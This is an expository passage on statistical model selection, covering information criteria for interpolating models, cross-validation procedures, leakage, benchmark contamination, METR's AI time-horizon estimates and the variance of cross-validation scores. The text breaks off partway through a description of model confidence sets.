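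One study tested whether Takeuchi's penalty tracks the gap between training loss and test loss, using more than 5,000 neural networks with 12 architectures and four image datasets. For each combination of architecture and dataset, it compared the penalty with the gap across networks trained with many different settings. The correlation was strong when the parameters greatly outnumbered the cases and generally weak when they did not. For one three-layer network with about 0.02 parameters per case, it was negative. The ratio of parameters to cases is only a rough guide to when the correlation is strong, because the learning rate and the starting weights also affect it.

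The computation requires heavy approximation. For one small image network, the exact matrices would need more than 200 terabytes of memory, so Naganuma and colleagues kept only the diagonal entries for the larger networks. They also estimated the penalty from validation data, so computing the score still requires held-out data. They left out batch normalization and data augmentation, two common training techniques that could move a network out of the regime.

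The correlations are within a single architecture, so they support using the penalty to compare training settings for one network, but not to compare a network with a forest. In one test, Naganuma and colleagues tried many settings for an image network and stopped the unpromising ones early. Stopping by Takeuchi's criterion kept the setting that was best in the end, while stopping by validation loss kept the third best. The test covered only one network and dataset. They also cite a 2026 benchmark of more than 40 measures for predicting the gap, which found that none was reliable everywhere.

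### A criterion for linear interpolators

Hu and Hodgkinson study the interpolating information criterion, which Hodgkinson and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the same average likelihood as BIC, but compares only models that fit the data exactly. For a minimum-norm linear regression with coefficients θ and a table of inputs X, it is

IIC = ln(Σ θⱼ²) + (1/n) ln det(XXᵀ) − ln n

Lower values are better. The first term penalizes large coefficients. The second measures sharpness, which is how quickly the training error would rise if the coefficients moved away from the exact fit. The units of the inputs don't matter, because doubling every input halves the coefficients and the changes in the two terms cancel.

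Hu and Hodgkinson tested the criterion on eight datasets, mostly of images, using regressions on varying numbers of random features. For minimum-norm fits, the rank correlation between the criterion and test error was at least 0.98 on seven datasets and 0.80 on the eighth. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the coefficients shrank steadily as features were added. On the datasets with a correlation of 1, preferring the fit with the smallest coefficients would have ranked the models just as well. They also report a harder case with polynomial features, where larger models did not keep improving. The criterion did not keep falling either, and it broadly followed the test error.

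The regression example with 50 useful inputs also tests the criterion, because its best interpolating fit is not the largest. The criterion averages about 0.6 with 110 inputs, 0.1 with 200 and 0.2 with 1,000, the same order as their errors on new inputs (3.12, 1.00 and 1.18). But it can't be used to compare any of these with the regression on 50 inputs, which has the lowest error of all, because that fit doesn't interpolate. Hu and Hodgkinson derive the criterion only for linear models, and acknowledge that a version for deep networks would be more useful.

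### Expressed information

Nikolaou proposes a criterion for classification that works with any kind of model. Imagine training the same method on many fresh samples and recording its prediction for one new case each time. If the prediction never changes, the noise in the training labels isn't affecting it. Nikolaou measures how much it changes with

V(x) = −Σₖ qₖ log₂ qₖ

where qₖ is the share of training samples that lead to prediction k at input x. V is 0 if the prediction is always the same. With two classes, it is about 0.47 if one sample in ten gives a different answer, and 1 if the answers split evenly. Nikolaou calls V the expressed information.

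With one dataset, the analyst can split the cases into two halves, train the method on each half, and measure how often the two resulting models disagree on other cases, which do not need labels. The halves must not overlap, because models trained on the same wrong labels tend to make the same mistakes. The criterion did worse when Nikolaou instead used the overlapping training sets of five-fold cross-validation.

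Nikolaou compared the criterion with held-out data on 15 small datasets, with three kinds of label noise and five random repetitions, making 225 cases. One set of candidates had six methods designed to interpolate, including a forest, boosted trees and a neural network. The other had 19 configurations and also included simpler models, such as logistic regression. The table shows the selected model's average excess error over the best candidate, in percentage points, measured on correct labels.

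| Selection method | Six interpolating models | All 19 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout set (20% of cases) | 1.36 | 3.26 |
| Two-part cross-validation | 0.98 | 2.13 |
| Five-part cross-validation | 0.56 | 1.96 |
| Noise-corrected five-part cross-validation | 0.57 | 1.49 |
| Lowest expressed information | 0.55 | 7.48 |

Among the six interpolating models, expressed information performed clearly better than the holdout set and as well as five-part cross-validation, with about a quarter of the computation. The holdout set was at a disadvantage because its labels were as noisy as the training labels. The experiment doesn't show whether the criterion would still perform better with clean labels, larger datasets or deep networks.

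On the full set of 19 candidates, V did far worse than any form of validation. V measures how much predictions vary, but not whether they are right. A model that predicts "no" for every case has a V of zero, and a very rigid model comes close to that even if it is consistently wrong. Interpolating models are usually flexible enough that their most common prediction is correct, so they differ mostly in how much their predictions vary. Choosing only among the candidates that interpolated did not solve the problem, because in 85 per cent of cases the best of the 19 did not fit the noisy labels and was therefore excluded. Nikolaou reports a similar limitation for numerical outcomes, where the criterion works well only if the candidates have similar bias.

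Nikolaou therefore recommends noise-corrected cross-validation for a mixed set of candidates and a single dataset. Testing on held-out labels exposes the rigid models' mistakes, and the correction accounts for labels that are wrong more often in one direction. For example, suppose 40 per cent of the true "yes" cases are recorded as "no", and no errors go the other way. If 70 per cent of the cases in a group are truly "yes", only 42 per cent will be labelled "yes", so ordinary cross-validation will favour a model that predicts "no". The corrected version estimates the error rates by comparing the recorded labels with the candidates' consensus, then adjusts the loss accordingly. Almost all of its advantage over ordinary five-part cross-validation came from datasets with such one-sided noise. When labels are equally likely to be wrong in either direction, the correction cannot change the ranking.

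## Splitting the data to estimate error on new cases

Cross-validation needs only a way to fit each model and a loss function, so it can compare a forest with a logistic regression. For this reason, Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, calls it arguably the most broadly applicable way to compare models. Lei traces the idea to Larson, who pointed out in 1931 that people usually apply a regression equation to data other than the data it came from.

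### Training, validation and test sets

With plenty of data, the simplest procedure is to split it once:

1. Divide the cases at random into a training set, a validation set and a test set, for example 60, 20 and 20 per cent of the data.
2. Fit every candidate model to the training set.
3. Score each fitted model on the validation set and choose the one with the lowest error.
4. Score the chosen model once on the test set and report that error.

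Data competitions such as Kaggle's also split the data once, as *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) notes.

For any model fitted in step 2, the average error on the validation set is an unbiased estimate of its new-input error, even if the model interpolates the training data. But the estimate is noisy when the validation set is small. If a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points with 100 validation cases and 1 point with 1,600. The split also leaves less data for fitting, which hurts most when data are scarce.

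### Cross-validation, step by step

Cross-validation uses every case for both fitting and scoring, but never in the same round. With k parts, usually called folds, the steps are:

1. Divide the cases at random into k folds of about equal size.
2. Set one fold aside and fit the model to the other k − 1.
3. Predict the outcomes in the fold set aside and record the losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each fold has been set aside once.
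5. Average the losses over all n cases.

The analyst does this for every candidate, using the same folds, and then refits the one with the lowest average to all the data.

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses as many folds as there are cases, so each model is fitted to all the cases but one. This usually takes n fits, but least squares needs only one. Let f̂₋ᵢ be the model fitted without case i. Then

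yᵢ − f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)) / (1 − hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the leverage of case i, meaning the weight of its own outcome in its own prediction. These are the weights that add up to the effective number of parameters.

To see why the formula works, suppose that case i's outcome had been exactly f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ). Adding a case that already lies on the fitted surface doesn't change a least-squares fit, so the prediction at xᵢ would still be f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ). If we now move the outcome to its real value yᵢ, the prediction moves by hᵢ times as much:

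f̂(xᵢ) = f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ) + hᵢ(yᵢ − f̂₋ᵢ(xᵢ))

Rearranging this gives the formula. For example, if the outcomes are 1, 2 and 6 and the model predicts their mean, 3, its error on the last outcome is 3. Each leverage is 1/3, so the leave-one-out error is 3/(1 − 1/3) = 4.5. Computing it directly gives the same result, since the mean without the 6 is 1.5, which is 4.5 below 6.

The leave-one-out shortcut also works for ridge regression and smoothing splines if the penalty is fixed in advance, but forests and neural networks have no such shortcut. Generalized cross-validation (GCV) replaces each leverage in the shortcut formula with the average leverage, p/n. For an interpolating model, the shortcut formula gives 0/0, because every training residual is zero and every leverage is 1.

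### The number of folds

Cross-validation slightly overstates the error of the final model, because it scores models trained on fewer cases. With five folds, each is trained on 80 per cent of the data. The table shows how much this can matter for the regression with 25 useless inputs, using expected errors calculated from Leeb's formula.

| Cases | True error of the final model | Leave-one-out | Ten folds | Five folds |
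|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.13 | 2.18 | 2.44 | 3.00 |
| 500 | 1.055 | 1.055 | 1.061 | 1.070 |

The number of folds hardly matters with 500 cases, but with 50, five-fold cross-validation overstates the complex model's error by about 40 per cent, while the plain average's error barely changes. Using few folds on a small dataset therefore favours simple models. That is right in this example but can be wrong when a complex model needs all the data to beat a simple one.

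Using more folds means fitting the model more times, and five or ten folds are common compromises. The result depends on how the cases fall into folds, so with small datasets it helps to repeat the procedure with new random folds and average the results. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, advise choosing the procedure to suit the problem.

### Stone's result

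AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation look very different, but they agree in large samples when AIC's conditions hold. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, proved this for the log score. Stone adds up the log-probability that each case receives from the model fitted without it:

leave-one-out log-likelihood = Σᵢ ln p₋ᵢ(yᵢ)

The simplest case is again estimating a mean when the noise variance is known to be 1. Every leverage is 1/n, so leaving a case out multiplies its prediction error by n/(n − 1). The expected sum of squared errors is n − 1 in the training data and n²/(n − 1) with leave-one-out. The difference is 2 + 1/(n − 1), or about 2 in large samples. The log-likelihood contains minus half the sum of squared errors, so leaving cases out lowers it by about 1, which is AIC's correction for one parameter.

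Stone's proof extends this to p parameters. Removing case i shifts the fitted parameters slightly, by an amount that depends on the slope of case i's log-likelihood and on the curvature of the total log-likelihood. The shift makes case i's outcome look less probable. When these losses are added up over all the cases, the total approaches

maximized log-likelihood − tr(I J⁻¹)

where I and J are the matrices in Takeuchi's penalty. If the model is true, the trace equals p, and multiplying by −2 gives AIC. If the model is wrong, leave-one-out still approximates Takeuchi's criterion, so it corrects for a wrong noise distribution without anyone having to estimate the matrices.

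The proof assumes a fixed number of parameters and a growing number of cases. In finite samples, AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation usually order models differently, as *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) notes. With 50 cases and 40 useless inputs, AIC ranks a model fitted to those inputs above the plain average more than half the time. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives that model an expected squared error of 6.85, compared with 1.02 for the average.

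Leave-one-out, like AIC, tends to keep useless parameters. Stone's result implies that if two nested models are both true and the larger has one extra parameter, leave-one-out picks the larger about 16 per cent of the time in large samples. Lei explains that k-fold cross-validation has the same weakness, because the true model and a slightly larger one predict almost equally well. Finding the true model reliably would require fitting on a shrinking fraction of the data as the sample grows, and scoring on the rest. This matters less for prediction, because a slightly oversized model can still be nearly as accurate as the best one.

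### Choosing and scoring on different data

When several models are compared, the lowest validation error usually underestimates that model's true error, even though each model's validation error is unbiased. Suppose 20 models are all truly 80 per cent accurate, and their measured accuracies have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest measured accuracy will average about 81.9 per cent, or about 82.5 per cent with 100 models. The model with that score is no better than the others, so its accuracy on a fresh test set would average 80 per cent.

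In practice the errors are correlated because the models are scored on the same cases. If some of these cases are unusually hard, every model does worse. With a correlation of 0.75, the bias for 20 models is about 0.9 points, instead of 1.9 with independent errors.

This selection bias can also reverse a comparison. Suppose an analyst tries 20 settings of a neural network, all truly 80 per cent accurate, and one regression that is truly 81 per cent accurate. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring network will beat the regression about 78 per cent of the time. The analyst can avoid this by choosing one network on the validation set and then comparing it with the regression on the test set. But if the analyst then adjusts the losing model and scores it on the test set again, the test set becomes another validation set.

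When there are too few cases for a separate test set, nested cross-validation can replace it:

1. Divide the cases into outer folds, for example five, and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining cases to choose among the candidates.
3. Refit the chosen candidate to all the remaining cases and score it on the outer fold.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the scores.

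With 20 candidates and five folds at both levels, this takes 505 fits. The average error over the outer rounds estimates the error of the whole procedure, including the choice of candidate. It doesn't describe any one model, because the chosen candidate may differ between rounds. To get a model to use, the analyst runs the ordinary cross-validation once more on all the data and fits the best candidate to all of it.

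### Matching the split to the intended use

Random splitting assumes that new cases will resemble the training cases as closely as the held-out cases do. This assumption often fails when cases come in groups. For example, a hospital might have ten scans from each of 200 patients. If it assigns scans to folds at random, almost every held-out scan will have others from the same patient in the training data. A flexible model can then score well by recognizing patients, which doesn't help with a new patient. Putting all of a patient's scans in the same fold prevents this. But if the hospital will only use the model on patients it has already scanned, the training data should include their earlier scans.

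Forecasts need a split by time. The analyst fits the model on data up to June and scores it on July, then fits it on data up to July and scores it on August, and so on. A random split would let the model train on August data to predict July. Similarly, ecologists predicting where a species lives in an unsurveyed region should hold out whole regions, because neighbouring sites share soil, weather and often the same animals.

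### Comparing curves for METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes data where the choice of split matters. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it measures their difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that an AI system is predicted to complete half the time. GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes, measured in human working time. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

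To estimate the time horizon, METR runs each AI system several times on each task and fits a logistic curve. If p is the probability that system j completes a task with a human time of t, then

ln[p/(1 − p)] = αⱼ − βⱼ log₂ t

The height αⱼ reflects the system's ability, and the slope βⱼ determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

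METR (2026) tried about a dozen curves for each AI system, including splines and running averages. It compared them by holding out one family of similar tasks at a time, because with a random split, models would be fitted to tasks closely related to the held-out ones. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system predicted best. When METR pulled each system's slope towards the average, held-out performance kept improving as the pull got stronger, until all the slopes were equal.

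Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the shared-slope curve, their baseline, with two new models using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They divided the 79 task families into five folds. Model 1 replaces log₂ t with a spline that never falls as tasks get longer and has the same shape for every AI system. Model 2 uses a similar spline but also gives each task its own hidden difficulty, so two tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI systems. This approach, item-response theory, comes from educational testing.

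Nguyen and Fithian used 12 metrics, each combining one of four scores with one of three ways of weighting the tasks. The scores were the log score, the Brier score and two scores that depend only on the estimated time horizons, one for 50 per cent success and one for 80 per cent. For the 80 per cent score, a failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon adds a penalty of 0.8, and a success on a longer task adds a penalty of 0.2. One weighting counted every task equally, another counted every family equally, and the third fell between the two.

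| Curve | Estimated separately for each AI system | Shared by all systems | Result on held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original logistic | Height and slope | Nothing | Worse than the baseline on 11 of 12 metrics |
| Shared-slope logistic (baseline) | Height | Slope | |
| Separate splines | Whole curve | Nothing | Did not beat the baseline in METR's tests |
| Model 1 | Height | Slope and spline | Better than the baseline on all 12 metrics |
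| Model 2 | Height | Slope, spline and spread of task difficulties | Better than the baseline on all 12 metrics |

Both a shared spline and a separate one can follow a bend in the data. Nguyen and Fithian think METR's splines probably failed because each was fit separately to one system. A separate spline gets its shape from that system's results on 228 tasks, many of which are far too easy or too hard for the system to be informative, so it follows noise. A shared spline gets one shape from all 26 systems, and each additional system adds only one parameter, its height.

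The shared spline is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI systems. A system whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. A logistic curve in log₂ t cannot represent this flat stretch. Most of the gain in held-out scores came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original 95 per cent confidence intervals.

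The 12 metrics are less independent than they look, because they all use the same runs and folds, and the Brier score is an average of scores like the two based on time horizons. For most individual AI systems, the confidence interval for the improvement includes zero, so the evidence of improvement comes mainly from the pooled results.

The new models may also make little difference to how the systems rank. After rescaling, Model 2's ability estimates match METR's time horizons almost exactly, with an R-squared of 0.996. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's simpler curve may measure ability well even where it gives the wrong value for how long humans take on the tasks that a system completes half the time.

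Cross-validation within these tasks can't show which curve would fit much longer ones. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people were timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer. Nguyen and Fithian's comparison used the older suite.

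### Repeated runs are not separate cases

When an AI system attempts the same task several times, the results tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 per cent of system–task pairs, every run succeeded or every run failed. If the runs were independent and the baseline's probabilities were correct, only about 60 per cent would be unanimous. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third.

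Tasks with the same human time differ a lot in difficulty for a given system, and repeating a run adds little information about other tasks. If an analyst assigned individual runs to folds at random, a rule that copied the system's other results on the same task would nearly always be right, but it would be useless for a new task.

Agreement between runs also makes AIC unreliable. In the extreme case where all eight runs on each task have the same result, counting them as independent cases multiplies every difference in log-likelihood by eight, but AIC's penalty stays at 2 per parameter. Selecting by AIC would then add a useless parameter about 62 per cent of the time instead of 16. To correct for this, Model 2 estimates how strongly the runs agree and gives repeated runs less weight.

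### Sampling rate and the choice of model

When a system changes over time, the analyst decides how often to measure it. Utkarsh and Abrams (2025) show in *Information Criteria Fail for Dynamical Systems* that this decision can change which model AIC and BIC select. In their main example, a quantity starts at 1 and decays at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time, and each of 2,000 measurements has noise with a standard deviation of 2.5. They use AIC to compare the true decay model with a model of noise around a constant.

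The decay model has two extra parameters, so its penalty is 4 higher. It wins only if the decay improves the fit by more than that. If the measurements are far apart, the quantity has almost vanished after the first few, and the rest contain only noise. If they are very close together, all 2,000 are over before the quantity has changed much. Utkarsh and Abrams derive approximate limits:

lower limit = 8λσ²/x₀²

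upper limit = M^(3/2) λx₀ / (4√3 σ)

where λ is the decay rate, σ the standard deviation of the noise, x₀ the starting value and M the number of measurements. With their numbers, AIC should select the decay model between about 5 and 516 measurements per unit of time. (The caption of their chart gives the upper limit as about 2,000, which doesn't match the formula.) BIC's penalty is larger, so the same approximation gives it a narrower range, from about 19 to 265.

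AIC's choice of model can also depend on the number of systems measured. In another example, with 100 measurements of each of several identical decaying systems, AIC selected a pure-noise model when there were fewer than about seven systems and a decay model when there were more.

The decay model loses because the measurements contain too little information about the decay. Utkarsh and Abrams instead attribute these failures to dependence between measurements, which violates an assumption of AIC. But the noise in their examples is independent, so the measurements are independent given their times.

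If the aim is prediction, choosing the noise model may not be a mistake. At one measurement per unit of time, the decay affects only a tiny part of the 2,000 units, and a constant predicts almost as well. At 1,000 measurements per unit, the experiment lasts 2 units, in which the quantity falls only from 1 to 0.82. A constant of about 0.91 predicts well over that period, but by time 30 the true value is 0.05. Randomly held-out measurements from the same 2 units wouldn't expose this error, because the constant scores well on them for the same reason it scores well on AIC. An analyst who needs predictions for time 30 has to hold out measurements from later times.

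### Leakage

Leakage happens when information about the held-out outcomes reaches the fitting process. The held-out error then underestimates the error on new cases, often most for flexible models, because they can use even slight information about those outcomes.

A common cause of overestimated accuracy is choosing inputs before splitting the data. Suppose there are 50 cases and 1,000 useless inputs, and the analyst keeps the input most correlated with the outcome across all 50 cases. Cross-validating a regression on that input will give an out-of-sample R-squared of roughly 0.2, but on new cases it would be about −0.2. The estimate is too high because the held-out cases were used to choose the input. The analyst has to repeat the choice within each round, using only that round's training cases. The same applies to any other step that uses the outcomes.

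Leakage can also come from the inputs. A model that predicts pneumonia from hospital records may use a prescription for antibiotics that a doctor wrote after making the diagnosis. Duplicate records cause leakage when one copy is in the training data and another is in the test set.

Some signs of leakage appear in the scores. No model can sustain an error below the variance of the noise, so an error that low suggests that the model has access to the answers. Another sign is a single input that provides almost all the accuracy. The best check is to score the model on cases collected after it was fitted. A large drop in accuracy means either that the held-out score was too optimistic or that the population has changed.

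Language models are especially prone to leakage because they learn from huge amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. Suppose model A answers 60 per cent of unseen questions correctly, but a fifth of a benchmark's questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 68 per cent. Model B, which has seen none of the questions, scores 65 per cent and ranks below A, although it would do better on new questions. Splitting the benchmark at random would not help, because both halves would contain questions that A has seen.

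Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions, or on questions written before and after its training data ended, helps detect leakage. If model A scored 68 per cent on the public questions and 60 on equally hard private ones, leakage would be a likely explanation. Rewording questions or changing the numbers in them can also reveal memorized answers.

METR compared AI systems' 50% time horizons with and without its public tasks, which make up about 15 per cent of the total. For most systems, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by no more than 5 to 10 per cent. But the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a few public machine-learning tasks, on which it succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 50 per cent for its predecessor.

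Leakage would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the system on any of the public tasks. The tasks involve optimizing code or models, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work in general. METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change an estimate. Testing the system on new private tasks of the same kind would help to distinguish real skill from memorized solutions, because only real skill would carry over.

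## Judging whether a difference in held-out error is real

A model's error on held-out data depends partly on which cases happened to be held out. Before choosing the model with the lower error, an analyst should check how much the difference in error between the models would vary across samples.

### A paired example

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, predict the same 1,000 test cases. Both are right on 740 cases and both are wrong on 155. Only A is right on 60, and only B is right on 45. A's accuracy is 80.0 per cent and B's is 78.5 per cent, so A leads by 1.5 percentage points.

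To find the standard error of this lead, give each case a score dᵢ of 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.015, which is A's lead, and

standard error = (standard deviation of dᵢ) / √n = 0.324 / 31.6 = 0.010

Model A leads by 1.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 and a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 3.5 points. If the models were equally accurate, one of them would lead by at least this much about 17 per cent of the time. These 1,000 cases therefore don't show which model is better. If the same pattern continued, A's lead would reach two standard errors at about 1,900 cases.

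Scoring both models on the same cases makes the comparison much more precise. If each model had its own sample of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 points, because one sample might contain more hard cases than the other. When the cases are shared, a hard case usually raises the error of both models, so its effect cancels out of the difference. Separate samples would need about 3,100 cases each to match the paired standard error.

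The accuracies alone are not enough to calculate the paired standard error. If A alone had been right on 20 cases and B alone on 5, A would still lead by 1.5 points, but the standard error would be 0.5 points and a gap this large would arise by chance only 0.4 per cent of the time. A published comparison should therefore include the case-by-case results.

The same formula works for any loss if dᵢ is the difference between the two models' losses on case i. If the cases come in groups, such as several scans per patient, the analyst should average dᵢ within each patient first and use the number of patients as n.

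### What cross-validation estimates

The calculation above treats the two models as fixed and the test cases as independent. Cross-validation fits a new model in each round, so it is less clear which model's error it estimates.

In *Cross-validation* (2021), Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani prove that for least squares with Gaussian noise, cross-validation estimates a fitting method's average error over possible training sets more accurately than it estimates the error of the particular model fitted. Given the training inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of that model's error.

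The proof starts by adding a linear function of the inputs to the outcomes. The fitted coefficients shift to match, but the residuals and the cross-validation errors do not change, so the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. The model's true error depends on how far its coefficients are from the true ones, and in Gaussian regression that distance is independent of the residuals.

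For example, with 100 cases, 20 independent inputs and a noise variance of 1, the fitted model's error on new cases averages about 1.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 between samples. The cross-validation estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.2 and gives almost no information about whether a particular sample produced a better or worse fit than usual.

This noise can also be much larger than the bias from fitting models to fewer cases. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) reports a simulated regression with 90 cases. The average cross-validation estimate, from models fitted to 80 cases, was 0.859, while the true average error of models fitted to all 90 was 0.851. That gap was negligible compared with the variation in the estimates.

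The average error is the right quantity for choosing between fitting methods. Someone who needs the error of a particular fitted model should score that model on a test set.

### Why the folds are not independent

Analysts often compute a standard error for cross-validation by dividing the standard deviation of the n held-out losses by √n. This would be right if the losses were independent, but each case is also used to fit the models that predict cases in other folds. With five folds, any two training sets share three-quarters of their cases. An outlier among the shared cases distorts both models, so their errors tend to move together.

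Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with yes-or-no outcomes and 1,000 inputs, only four of which affected the outcome, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. They would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of the K-fold error estimate is unbiased for every distribution of the data. One reason is that the shared training cases can raise or lower all the held-out losses together. A single run doesn't reveal this shift because the spread of the losses stays the same.

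Bates and colleagues propose a method that takes more computation. The analyst sets one fold aside, runs cross-validation on the remaining data, and compares the estimate with the error on the fold set aside. Repeating this over many splits shows how far cross-validation estimates tend to be from the true error. They call the method nested cross-validation, but it serves a different purpose from the procedure of the same name used for choosing among candidates. In their simulations, its intervals had roughly the right coverage in many cases where the usual intervals did not.

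### Choosing the cross-validation procedure

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derive an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validation score. If an analyst repeats k-fold cross-validation R times with new random folds and averages the results, then

variance = sampling variance + (split noise of one run) / R

Sampling variance comes from which cases are in the dataset, and split noise from how those cases fall into folds. Repeating cross-validation with new splits reduces only the split noise. Analysts who report the spread across repeated runs as the score's uncertainty leave out the sampling variance, which is usually much larger.

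K-fold cross-validation tests every case equally often. The main alternative, Monte Carlo cross-validation, draws a new random test set each time, so it may test some cases three times and others never. With ten random splits that each hold out 10 per cent of the data, this unevenness nearly doubles the part of the variance that comes from the test cases. Ten-fold cross-validation also requires ten fits but avoids this increase.

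O'Connell and Speiser show that in large samples the main part of the variance is the same for any number of folds, although many statisticians believe that leave-one-out has a high variance because its training sets overlap so much. Leave-one-out also avoids the noise that comes from splitting the data at random. It has the lowest variance of any k-fold procedure as long as the sampling variance does not rise with the size of the training set, a condition they expect ordinary models to meet. In their simulations with 250 cases, the variance for squared error and the Brier score fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out.

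They conclude that, for a fixed number of fits, using more folds is usually better than repeating cross-validation, for example one 50-fold run instead of five ten-fold runs. This advice depends on a further condition about how pairs of cases jointly affect the score, and they give examples where the conditions fail. It also concerns only the precision of one model's score, so it does not fix leave-one-out's tendency to keep useless parameters.

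The advice changes for the AUC, the share of yes–no pairs of cases in which the model gives the "yes" case the higher score. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation compares only cases in the same fold, about a tenth of the pairs. Five folds gave lower variance than ten at every sample size in the simulations. A paired version compares every pair by holding out each combination of a fold of "yes" cases and a fold of "no" cases. This takes 100 model fits with ten folds.

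The theory also shows that, in large samples, the usual standard error is adequate for a model scored by the same smooth loss that it was fitted to minimize, such as a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by the log score. With other losses, refitting the model adds a variance term that the usual formula omits. For the Brier score in the simulations, that term was 45 per cent of the main part of the variance, so the usual standard error would be about a quarter too small. Bootstrapping the whole procedure captures the term, but O'Connell and Speiser estimate that it takes thousands of fits.

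The variance of held-out errors from a single fit does not include the randomness of fitting. A neural network's results depend on its random starting weights, so anyone comparing networks also needs to refit each one from several starting points.

### When intervals fail for a difference

To compare two methods by cross-validation, an analyst can take the differences between their held-out losses and compute a standard error as in the paired example. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, show that the resulting interval can be badly wrong even when the interval for each method's own error is right. (Their intervals are for the average error of the models fitted in that run.)

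The standard theory guarantees valid intervals if the following ratio approaches zero as n, the number of training cases, grows:

relative instability = n × γ / σ²

Here γ measures how much the loss on a new case changes when someone replaces one training case, and σ² measures how much the loss varies across new cases. For a single method, σ² stays roughly constant because the noise in the outcomes remains. When we subtract the losses of two similar methods, most of the noise cancels, so σ² shrinks towards zero as the methods' predictions converge. The interval is then reliable only if γ also shrinks fast enough.

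Bayle and colleagues prove that this fails for two lasso regressions with slightly different penalties. They also study soft-thresholding, a simpler relative of the lasso that moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. Their simulations used ten inputs, six of which had no effect, with noise of standard deviation 10, ten folds, and between 100 and 100,000 cases. The penalties were √n and √n + 1.

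| Interval for | σ² | γ | Relative instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of one soft-thresholding fit | Constant | Falls as 1/n² | Falls as 1/n |
| Difference between two, six useless inputs | Falls as 1/n² | Falls as 1/(n²√n) | Grows as √n |
| Difference between two, no useless inputs | Falls as 1/n² | Falls as 1/n⁴ | Falls as 1/n |
| Difference between two ridge regressions | Falls as 1/n² | Falls as 1/n⁴ | Falls as 1/n |

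In the second row, the relative instability increases about tenfold as the training set grows from 900 to 90,000 cases. The useless inputs cause this because their estimated coefficients often lie near the threshold at which the method sets them to zero. The coefficients vary by about 1/√n between samples, and replacing one case moves them by about 1/n, so the chance that one replacement pushes a coefficient across the threshold is about 1/√n. Such a crossing can make the small gap between the two models appear or disappear.

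The gap is so small that someone who only needs good predictions could use either model. With 1,000 cases in this example, the formula for σ² gives a standard error of about 0.0014 for the difference, while the squared error itself is about 100. But a researcher could tune a method slightly, get an interval that excludes zero, and report an improvement that isn't there.

Bayle and colleagues also give a safer interval. The analyst computes a 97.5 per cent interval for each method's error. The lower end of the interval for the difference is the first method's lower end minus the second's upper end, and the upper end is the first's upper end minus the second's lower end. This interval covers the difference at least 95 per cent of the time in large samples if each separate interval is valid. However, it loses the advantage of pairing, so for classifiers A and B it would run from −4.2 to 7.2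 points instead of −0.5 to 3.5. Bayle and colleagues do not claim that other algorithms behave like the lasso, and they leave open whether relative instability always makes the usual interval invalid.

### Model confidence sets

An analyst comparing more than two models can report a group of them instead of a single winner. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) introduced a procedure for constructing a set that contains the best model with a chosen level of confidence. If the data carry little information, the set contains many models.

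As *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) describes it, the procedure starts with every candidate and repeats two steps:

1. Test whether all the remaining models have the same expected loss. If the test does not reject this, stop and keep them all.
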